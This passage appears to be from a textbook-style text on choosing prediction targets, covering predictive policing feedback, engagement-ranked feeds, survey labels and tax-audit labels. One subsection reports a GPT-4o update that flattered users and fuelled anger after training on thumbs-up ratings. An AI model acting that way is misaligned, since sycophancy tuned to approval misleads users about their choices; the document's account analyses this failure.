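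A department can apply this correction without changing the vendor's software, because it only filters the input data. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm, using Lum and Isaac's data for two Oakland districts where the correct division of patrols was 57% to 43%. Without the filter, the algorithm's division varied wildly between simulated years and didn't settle on that figure. With the filter, it still fluctuated, but around the correct figure.

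The urn model and its correction depend on several assumptions. The first is that officers find crime at a rate that matches the true one, so the correction fails if an officer stops more people in East. The second is that patrols don't deter crime. If they do, recorded crime will fall where the police go, and the forecasts may send patrols elsewhere instead of keeping them in the same area. The third is that every area has some chance of a visit. Many departments patrol only the highest-ranked areas, and reweighting can't make up for the missing data from areas that officers never visit. A department could address this by assigning a few patrols at random.

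Lum and Isaac's simulation likewise assumes that extra patrols lead to extra records, and it estimates drug use from surveys that people may not answer truthfully. The vendors' main objection was that nobody used their products this way. That is a defense of the products as sold, but it doesn't show that a department could safely add drug arrests to its data.

### The Los Angeles trial

A trial with real patrols provided a partial test. Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department gave officers a daily map of twenty 500-by-500-foot boxes to patrol when they had time. Each day's map was randomly assigned to be one drawn up by an algorithm or one drawn up by a police analyst, and officers didn't know which they had. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* reports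 the effects on crime there and in a similar trial in Kent, England.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day in Los Angeles. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested didn't differ significantly, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). The total number of arrests was about the same in two divisions and slightly lower on algorithm days in the third.

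Inside the boxes, though, police made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm finding places with more crime, so they also compared arrests per 100 crimes.

| Division | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 | 0.009 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 | 0.34 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 | 0.75 |

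This is better evidence about what officers do with a map than a simulation is. It counts against the idea that replacing an analyst with an algorithm that uses victims' reports of property crime will greatly change whom the police arrest.

It provides much less evidence about feedback. Both maps directed officers to supposed hot spots, so comparing them couldn't reveal any bias that the analyst and the algorithm shared. The maps also alternated within the same divisions, so no division followed the algorithm alone for long enough to show the long-term effects of a feedback loop. And the system didn't learn from arrests. If it had, the doubling of arrests inside the algorithm's boxes could have started a loop.

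Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether arrests in both conditions were biased, or whether the algorithm led to more stops and searches. They are pessimistic about systems that use arrests, or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue. Akpinar and colleagues describe Brantingham's team as affiliated with PredPol. An independent replication would therefore be useful, although random assignment left the team less room to interpret the results favourably.

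A trial in Pittsburgh suggests that patrols needn't produce many records. Akpinar and colleagues report that officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. The study itself, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), explains that its designers chose offences whose reporting depends less than most on police presence. So few arrests provided little data for a feedback loop. In another trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, researchers found no statistical evidence that predictions reduced crime.

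### Simulating feedback before deployment

A police department can look for a feedback loop before it sends anyone on patrol. It needs to be able to run the vendor's software on invented data, and to know which past records came from the public and which from officers. Lum and Isaac's code, which Ensign and colleagues reused, shows that the department doesn't need access to the software's internal workings.

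1. Invent a true pattern of crime. A victimisation survey is the best starting point. Include two areas with the same amount of crime but very different numbers of past records.
2. Decide how crimes enter the records. Give each area its own reporting rate, and let officers discover additional crimes where they patrol.
3. Run the forecasting software for each simulated day, with the training period and patrol rule that the department plans to use. Ensign and colleagues trained on the previous 180 days. If the department will always patrol the top twenty boxes, the simulation should too.
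4. Add the new reports and discoveries to the data, and continue for at least a year. Repeat the whole simulation many times, because a single run may be misleading. Ensign and colleagues did 300.
5. Compare each area's share of patrols with its share of true crime. The two matched areas should end up with similar shares. Also check how much crime a place needs before the software selects it, since a district can get the right number of patrols in the wrong streets.
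6. Repeat without the discovered crimes, then with the discoveries reweighted. If either change moves patrols closer to the true pattern, feedback was probably part of the problem. If the error remains, unequal reporting is a more likely cause.

The results will depend on the assumptions, so the department should vary them. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates patrols in Baltimore using several assumptions that could be wrong: recorded crimes are all the crimes that happened, every neighbourhood has the same reporting rate, patrols don't deter crime, and detection depends only on the number of officers. The paper notes that officers might search harder in places the model has labelled risky, and that the direction of the bias could reverse over longer periods. The department should at least try a version in which patrols prevent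 some crime and one in which officers search harder in predicted hot spots.

Scores for individuals can also produce feedback. A high score may lead a judge to order closer supervision, which makes a new arrest more likely if the person reoffends. The later record then appears to confirm the score. The same kind of simulation could model this feedback, with defendants in place of neighbourhoods and supervision in place of patrols.

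### Use and regulation up to 2026

The estimate that more than 60% of the US population lives where courts use pretrial risk scores dates from 2019 and may no longer hold in 2026. Liu and colleagues contrast New Jersey with California. New Jersey adopted algorithmic assessments in 2017 as it moved away from cash bail, and its use of pretrial detention fell. California voters rejected a similar plan after campaigners warned that the scores were inaccurate and biased. Liu and colleagues caution that the effect of a score is hard to separate from the effects of reforms introduced with it, so New Jersey's experience isn't strong evidence for the score itself.

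The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the best-known place-based forecasting product, in 2020. The company, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places, or tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. Other tools that estimate a person's risk of reoffending count as high-risk, so they fall under the duties that the EU has postponed.

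## Clicks as a label for value to the user

A platform can ask its users whether a post was worth their time, whereas a court can't learn much by asking defendants whether they have committed another crime. The platform can also ask before it changes what anyone sees. Yet most feeds still rank posts mainly by what users are likely to do.

### How a feed ranks posts

People on Twitter, now called X, write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform's software removes illegal material, picks a set of candidate posts for each user, and ranks them. Ranking requires a number for every post, which the software can get from a prediction of the user's behaviour but not from the aim of keeping them entertained.

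In April 2023, Twitter predicted ten kinds of behaviour, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) describe in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They included reposting, replying, watching a video and staying on a post for at least two minutes. A feed of this kind adds up the predictions with weights, roughly as follows:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

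Each probability comes from a model trained on its own label, and the weights on these probabilities matter as much as the labels. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, a post with a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a like outranks a post with a 20% chance of a like and no chance of a reply.

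The case for ranking by behaviour rests on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. Someone who reads a post could have spent the time on something else, and they know their own tastes better than a designer does. They may say in a survey that they like long articles on foreign policy, then spend the evening reading about football. Behavioural records also cover every user and don't depend on the wording of a survey question.

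To see what can go wrong, suppose 1,000 people see item A, 1,000 see item B, and the platform asks everyone who clicks whether the item was worthwhile.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 (10%) | 60 (6%) |
| Clickers who call it worthwhile | 30% | 80% |
| Worthwhile clicks | 30 (3%) | 48 (4.8%) |
| Other clicks | 70 | 12 |

A feed that ranks by clicks will put A first, but B gives more people something they value. The share of viewers who have a worthwhile click is P(click) × P(worthwhile | click), and a click model predicts only the first factor. A would belong first only if more than 48% of its clicks were worthwhile.

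Some people who feel cheated by A will learn to ignore items like it, as a defender of revealed preference could point out. But people also keep doing things they already know they'll regret.

### When people choose what they don't want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl may love them, or may hope that the host will move the bowl out of reach. A kind host who refills the bowl because she ate the chips may make the guest's evening worse, though refilling a bowl of salad would be fine.

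In their model, each user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a forward-looking side, system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. They also assume that the platform wants only to make users happy, so greed can't explain the result. The model has four quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
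- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A session has two parts. System 2 stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v̄ − W from each. It then wants to leave, but the user keeps scrolling until an item fails to hook system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W in lost time. So

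session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second figure would be negative, the user doesn't open the app. The table shows some results for W = 1 and v̄ = 1.5.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
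| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more again | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows would look the same to a platform that records only session length, though the user gets seven times as much value from one as from the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net value. As long as the user still gains something, the platform can lengthen sessions by making the content a little more moreish without driving the user away. Engagement therefore rises steadily until the user abruptly quits.

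More moreish content can be better for users, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v̄ rises with moreishness, as 1.5 + 0.4p. The user's value then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5 before it falls, while sessions keep getting longer. Up to the peak, a platform that maximises engagement also helps its users.

The model shows how the revealed-preference argument can fail, but not how often it does. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media didn't seem less happy, and some seemed happier. These results fit the model but don't identify moreishness as the cause. The model also relies on an assumption about which side of a person counts, but someone who says they want less celebrity gossip could be wrong about what gives them pleasure.

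In the model, system 2, the user's deliberate thinking, decides whether to open the app, so return visits should be a better label than session length. But return visits drop off late, because the user leaves only once a visit is worth nothing to them. People who misjudge how a visit will go might return even after that.

### Anchoring value to one explicit signal

Many platforms let users say that they don't want something. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used one such signal in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* to work out how strongly each kind of behaviour indicates value. They studied notifications in which Twitter recommends a tweet. Users could click "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value. They call the button an anchor because it links the other behaviours to value.

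Suppose that users value half of their notifications and press the button on 2% of the total, but only on ones they don't value. They then press it on 4% of unwanted notifications. Now suppose that they press it on only 0.4% of the notifications whose tweets they replied to. If replying doesn't itself affect whether people press the button, 10% of those notifications were unwanted (0.4/4) and users valued the other 90%.

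Clicks break that condition, because people often open a tweet before deciding that they don't like it. If users press the button on 3% of the notifications they click, the same calculation implies that they value only 25% of those notifications. Milli, Belli and Hardt found this problem in data from millions of users. In their first realistic model, most behaviours seemed to be evidence that the user did not value the notification. They then let clicking or opening a notification affect the chance of pressing the button. The table gives the estimated probability that a user values a notification after each behaviour, starting from 0.5.

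| Behaviour | Without the link to the button | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watch the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Click a link in the tweet | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Reply | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stay for over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The second column looks much more sensible, but the figure for clicks depends on a further assumption, that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random. The researchers used those notifications to estimate how often people click on notifications they don't value, so that they could separate the effect of clicking from the effect of value. Suppose users click 20% of random notifications and 30% of those an algorithm chose, and that they value half of the chosen ones. Unwanted notifications then account for a third of the clicks on chosen notifications (0.5 × 20/30), and the other two-thirds are on notifications users value. This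 calculation doesn't use the button. Milli, Belli and Hardt warn that an algorithm tuned for clicks may attract more of them for reasons other than value, which would make the figure too high.

The researchers chose the anchor with some care. People also use a "favourite" to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, so it is a less clear positive signal than it seems. They suggest checking the finished measure against surveys, complaints and users who quit, but they report checking only whether the probabilities come out in a plausible order.

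The high figure for replies is a reason for caution because, as the researchers point out, people reply to things that make them angry. The anchor can detect unwanted material only if people complain about it, and someone who enjoys an argument at the time may never press "See less often", even if they later wish they hadn't seen the tweet.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In an audit first released in 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues put the question to users directly. That February, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, saying for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel.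 The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

The table compares the algorithm's tweets with the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
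| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than a chronological list. That is a disappointing gain from predicting ten kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't suggest that engagement is worthless as a label. The algorithm failed on political tweets, where users preferred the chronological list, and an overall average would have hidden this. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm, so a team that looked only at behaviour would have judged it a success.

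Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by users' answers. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. However, nearly all of the change came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between this feed and the algorithm's.

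So a feed can give users what they say they want and still show them less of what their opponents think. Whether that makes the label wrong depends on the goal. If the platform also cares about political hostility, that is a second construct, which users' stated preferences don't capture. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between tweets with the same score, the new feed contained much less hostility towards out-groups and didn't show people more tweets from their own side.

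The side effect may not be general. The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, and few of them may have been civil tweets from opponents. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. These feeds had less in common with the engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered ones did, but exposure to opposing political views was similar. That study also used a limited pool of posts.

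#### Values and replies on X

In September and October 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 US users of X about their values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, and had a language model label the values in posts from accounts those users followed. A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's own ranking of the values matched the ranking in the posts, and −1 that it was reversed.

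The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with users' values. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of this. Posts that users liked or reposted tended to match their values, but posts they replied to matched less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). If people reply to posts they object to, and X counts a reply as strong evidence of interest, the feed will show them more of them, creating a feedback loop like the one with police patrols.

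Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally. Their data on individual behaviour are also thin, with only 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which suggests about 65 replies. People may also want to see posts that clash with their values. Someone who cares about nature, for example, may want to read about an oil spill. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt the 93% that the anchored model assigned to replies, at least outside notifications.

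### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had tried to move away from passive measures of engagement several years earlier. In January 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour posts from friends and family and show less from publishers and brands, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). He said he expected people to spend less time on the site but to find that time more valuable.

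*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal company documents to report that Facebook called its new goal "meaningful social interactions" and measured it with points.

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The company then adjusted the points according to how close the people were. The construct was better than time spent, because it was based on research suggesting that talking to others is better for people than passive viewing. But the points didn't distinguish a kind comment from a furious one. A person who wrote a long complaint about a post could add as much to its score as thirty people who liked it.

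Digiday's *‘This change will take some time to figure out’* reported that Facebook had told publishers it would value comments, shares and messages above likes. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list, about things that white people are guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti said that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

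Political parties also adapted to the change. A Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

This combines Kerr's folly with a faulty label. Comments might have been a fair sign of meaningful conversation when nobody was trying to attract them, but the relationship between comments and value changed once publishers began writing posts to earn points. Facebook couldn't have detected this change by testing the formula on old posts, because those were written before the formula was in use.

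The evidence has weaknesses. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the formula, and the political parties were describing their own motives. Facebook replied that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before it existed. Hagey and Horwitz also report that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but the period measured began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the formula changed.

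There were also benefits. Users found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant ones, and the fall in comments slowed. But when Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. Facebook thus had a warning from its surveys within months, while its measure of daily use mostly improved.

Staff proposed repairs, including no longer giving extra weight to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook made that change for civic and health posts in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg wouldn't extend it if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, the faulty label the repairs were meant to fix.

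### Thumbs-up ratings and ChatGPT

Explicit approval seems closer to value than a comment is, but it can also mislead. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

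In the final stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably increased the sycophancy.

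Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at measures including thumbs-up ratings, comparisons between answers, and usage. These users seemed to like it, but that was weak reassurance because a model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company put more weight on the users' reactions and released it. It now says this was the wrong decision and has promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the numbers look good.

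*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on OpenAI's forum, reproduces an earlier explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how an answer feels when the user reads it. Someone who asks whether to leave their job may enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant and find out months later that it wasn't.

OpenAI's account can't show how much the ratings contributed, because it is an early assessment by the company responsible and several things changed at once. But it suggests that approval and disapproval aren't equally informative, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This fits the choice of a negative button as the anchor for Twitter's notifications.

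### Surveys as labels

Surveys can ask about value to the user more directly than any button does. Their main drawback as training data is that few people answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" after about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of those requests get a click, which leaves less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

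The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Kuaishou shows the question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so the answers leave out people who disliked the video and left immediately. This is another case of selective labels.

People's answers may also measure the wrong thing. People may say they want serious news because it sounds better, or because they think the researcher wants to hear it. They may tire of the questions, as the Twitter participants might have after twenty tweets. Even honest and complete answers about single videos can't measure regret about a whole evening. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the harm comes from staying too long, and a user might be satisfied with each of fifty videos but still wish they had stopped at ten.

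These objections have partial answers. A platform can train a model to predict survey responses, then use its predictions for all users. Many platforms already do this, according to Milli and colleagues, who cite a workshop of 18 experts from industry and academia. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), the workshop's summary, concludes that non-engagement signals have much unrealised potential but the quantity and quality of data remain serious barriers. The experts also agreed that using surveys in ranking can keep users on a platform for longer, which gives companies a commercial reason to try it.

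Kuaishou went further and trained its ranking model directly on survey answers. Because behavioural data would otherwise outweigh the few answers, Li and colleagues gave the answers their own set of parameters. A further step then trains the main model to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. In a seven-day trial on 5.1% of traffic, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in one part of the service and 0.5% in another, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a per cent in both.

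Satisfaction and watch time rose together, which is encouraging. But the company tested its own system, the gains were small, and a week is too short to show whether users will later regret the extra time. The company also measured success partly with the same question that supplied the training labels, much as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings.

The Kuaishou team checked the survey's convergent validity by comparing answers with behaviour. Users engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with the others, so they probably weren't answering at random. This agreement can't show that the survey is a better measure than behaviour, because evidence for that would have to come from cases where the two disagree.

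How a platform asks users what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared a baseline feed with one built from what they had said they wanted. After an interview, 48% preferred the new feed and 29% preferred the baseline (p = 0.004). After a structured manual process for specifying their wishes, the split was 33% to 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An interview may help people work out what they want, but their preference on first seeing a new feed is still a judgment made in the moment.

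#### Testing a label with a survey

Even when a platform has too few answers to train on, it may have enough to test a label. If twenty people who clicked item A and twenty who clicked item B answered the survey, we would expect about 6 and 16 of them to call the item worthwhile. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Before changing a feed, a team could run a check like this:

1. Collect the posts that each candidate label would rank highest for a sample of users, along with some random ones. If every post comes from the old engagement feed, the survey can't show what that feed leaves out.
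2. Ask people about posts whether or not they clicked. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) recommends surveys partly because they reach "passive" users, who leave few other signs of what they think. Its researchers were also considering whether to offer rewards for answering.
3. Ask about each post straight away, and about the whole session a day later.
4. Report the answers separately for different kinds of post and different groups of users.
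5. Keep these answers out of the training data, and use at least one question that no model has learned to predict.

Because a survey can't show how publishers will respond to the new label, the team could also show the proposed formula to a few people who write headlines or run political campaigns and ask what they would post to score well.

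## Comparing and repairing candidate labels

Several labels may pass every test and still lead a model to select different people. The tutoring district might have three left: end-of-year results, teachers' ratings, and marks in the first term of the following year. It can compare them by training a model on each and keeping everything else the same.

1. Train one model per label, with the same algorithm, features and past pupils.
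2. Apply every model to pupils who weren't in the training data, and let each model fill the same two hundred places.
3. Compare the lists. If two labels agree on 190 pupils, the choice between them concerns only ten places, and staff can read the files of the pupils in dispute.
4. Check each list against every label. What share of the pupils with poor results does it reach, and what share of those with low ratings or low first-term marks?

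Each model will usually do best on the label it was trained on, so the useful measure is how much worse it does on the others. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared three health labels this way, the model trained on total cost beat the one trained on avoidable cost only at predicting total cost.

### Combining labels

The district doesn't have to settle on one label. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, study what happens when an organisation ranks people by an index of several predictions:

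index = α₁ × (prediction of label 1) + α₂ × (prediction of label 2) + …

The weights α are nonnegative and add up to 1. Allegheny County similarly ranks homeless people for housing by adding up their predicted chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency visits within a year.

The predictions first need a common scale, such as percentiles or standard deviations from the average. The choice of scale affects the ranking, so it works like a second, less visible set of weights. A team could also combine the labels first and train one model on the result. With ordinary linear regression, averaging the labels before training gives the same result as averaging the predictions afterward, because each prediction is a weighted sum of past labels.

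Suppose the district has one place left and three pupils who might take it. The scores show predicted need in standard deviations.

| Pupil | Need, by test result | Need, by teacher's rating | Index with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cal | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Ana would get the place if only test results counted, and Cal would get it if only teachers' ratings counted. Ben, who ranks first on neither label, would get it if test results had any weight between one-third and two-thirds.

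Watson-Daniels and colleagues call this dependence of decisions on the choice of target "multi-target multiplicity". They measure it as the share of people whom some weights would select and others wouldn't. To find these people, they compute the best and worst rank that any weights could give each person. They do this with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some unknowns are yes-or-no answers, such as whether one person ranks above another. A second program finds the largest and smallest number of people from a given group who could be selected. With only three labels, a team without such software could approximate these results well by trying all 231 combinations of weights in steps of 0.05.

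Watson-Daniels and colleagues tried this on the synthetic version of Obermeyer's patient data. They used total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions as labels, and selected 3% of patients. Switching between the three labels changed the selected patients' share of each kind of cost by less than five percentage points, but changed the share of Black patients among them by more than ten. They then searched for the label weights that selected the most Black patients, and checked the result on patients they hadn't used in the search. The best weights were 0.95 on chronic conditions, 0.05 on total cost and 0 on avoidable cost, so in this case the search came close to choosing a single label.

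In a smaller version of the data, changing the weights could alter the decision for nearly 5% of patients. Keeping one label but replacing its best model with one almost as accurate could alter about 1% to 2% of decisions, depending on the label. These figures are only roughly comparable because, by the paper's formulas, the first is a share of all patients and the second is a share of those selected.

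### Choosing weights for a fairer result

Watson-Daniels and colleagues argue that it is legitimate to search for the weights that help a disadvantaged group most. If each label would be a reasonable basis for handing out places, any mixture of them should be reasonable too. Putting all the weight on cost is also a choice of weights, and the hospital has no obvious duty to prefer it. When different weightings select patients with similar amounts of illness and cost, choosing the one that reaches more Black patients sacrifices little on either measure.

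The first objection concerns the person who misses out. If Ben gets the last place, Ana can point out that another defensible set of weights would have given it to her, and the district has no good answer if it chose the weights after seeing the lists. An official could also use the same search just as easily to favour a group that was already ahead. There may be a legal risk too. Isley and colleagues warn that a related technique might count as illegal "balancing". It removes information about gender from applicants' data, which pushes a model towards admitting men and women in proportion to their numbers.

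The argument in favour depends on the premise that every label has merit. That is doubtful in the health example, because Obermeyer's audit had already shown that total cost understates Black patients' needs. A team with evidence like that should drop the label, not look for weights that offset its bias. If the remaining labels each record a real part of the goal, the team can, before seeing who gets selected, write down a range of weights that the goal would justify. Using fairness to choose within that range seems defensible to me as a rule of thumb only if the team has set the range honestly, so someone outside the team should review it.

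The team can also report how many decisions don't depend on the weights. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that when a programme had room for 10% of patients, more than half of the places would go to the same patients whatever the weights, so the choice of weights doesn't make those places arbitrary. If the share were very low, the organisation would have reason to reconsider its goal, or to doubt whether it should allocate places by prediction at all.

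### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits well under 1% of individual tax returns, so its choice of label affects which taxpayers it audits. Predicting whether taxpayers have underreported tax can lead to very different audits from predicting how much they have underreported. A taxpayer with a 90% chance of owing another $1,000 has an expected shortfall of $900, while one with a 40% chance of owing another $20,000 has an expected shortfall of $8,000. A model trained on the yes-or-no label would rank the first taxpayer higher, while one trained on the dollar amount would rank the second higher.

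*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compared the two labels using about 72,000 randomly chosen audits from 2010 to 2014. The yes-or-no label was "yes" for anyone who had underreported by more than $200. Each model selected 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate in those years. The table shows the results scaled up to the whole country for one year.

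| Model | Label | Underreported tax found | Audits that found nothing substantial | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes or no | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Yes or no | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Dollars | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

Linear discriminant analysis is a simple method that resembles what the IRS has used in the past. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, is more flexible and was much better at finding people who had underreported, but its audits found half as much money as those chosen by linear discriminant analysis. Its audits were concentrated on low-to-middle and middle incomes, and none were in the top fifth. Training a random forest on dollars instead more than tripled the money found and moved audits towards high earners, who underreport more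 often and by larger amounts.

Black and colleagues also tried keeping the yes-or-no label and adding fairness constraints. Requiring the model to catch the same share of underreporters at every income level cut the money found to $0.69 billion. Changing the label therefore did far more good than constraining a model trained on the wrong one. But under the new label, nearly a quarter of the audits fell on people who had done nothing substantially wrong, compared with about one in 28 under the yes-or-no label.

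#### Refundable credits and race

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined a third label. A refundable tax credit can bring a taxpayer's bill below zero, and the government then pays them the difference. The largest such credit is the Earned Income Tax Credit, for working people on low and middle incomes. According to public documents, the IRS's main programme for auditing people who claim it looks for credits they weren't entitled to, not for all the tax they owe.

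The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They used two methods that should err in opposite directions, and checked this against North Carolina voter records in which people had stated their race. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Among people claiming the credit, the more conservative method gave audit rates of 3.00% for Black taxpayers and 1.04% for others.

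Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing the same number of claimants to see how much the label mattered. The rows for actual amounts are based on perfect knowledge, which the IRS could never have.

| Claimants ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
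| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

Targeting all underreported tax reverses the disparity. The largest underreported amounts come from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits mostly involve children whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. Audits found this error on an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that differences in marriage rates contribute to this gap, because people can't claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

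The gap is wider for predicted overclaims than for actual ones, so the prediction model adds some disparity beyond what comes from the label.

#### What the labels cost

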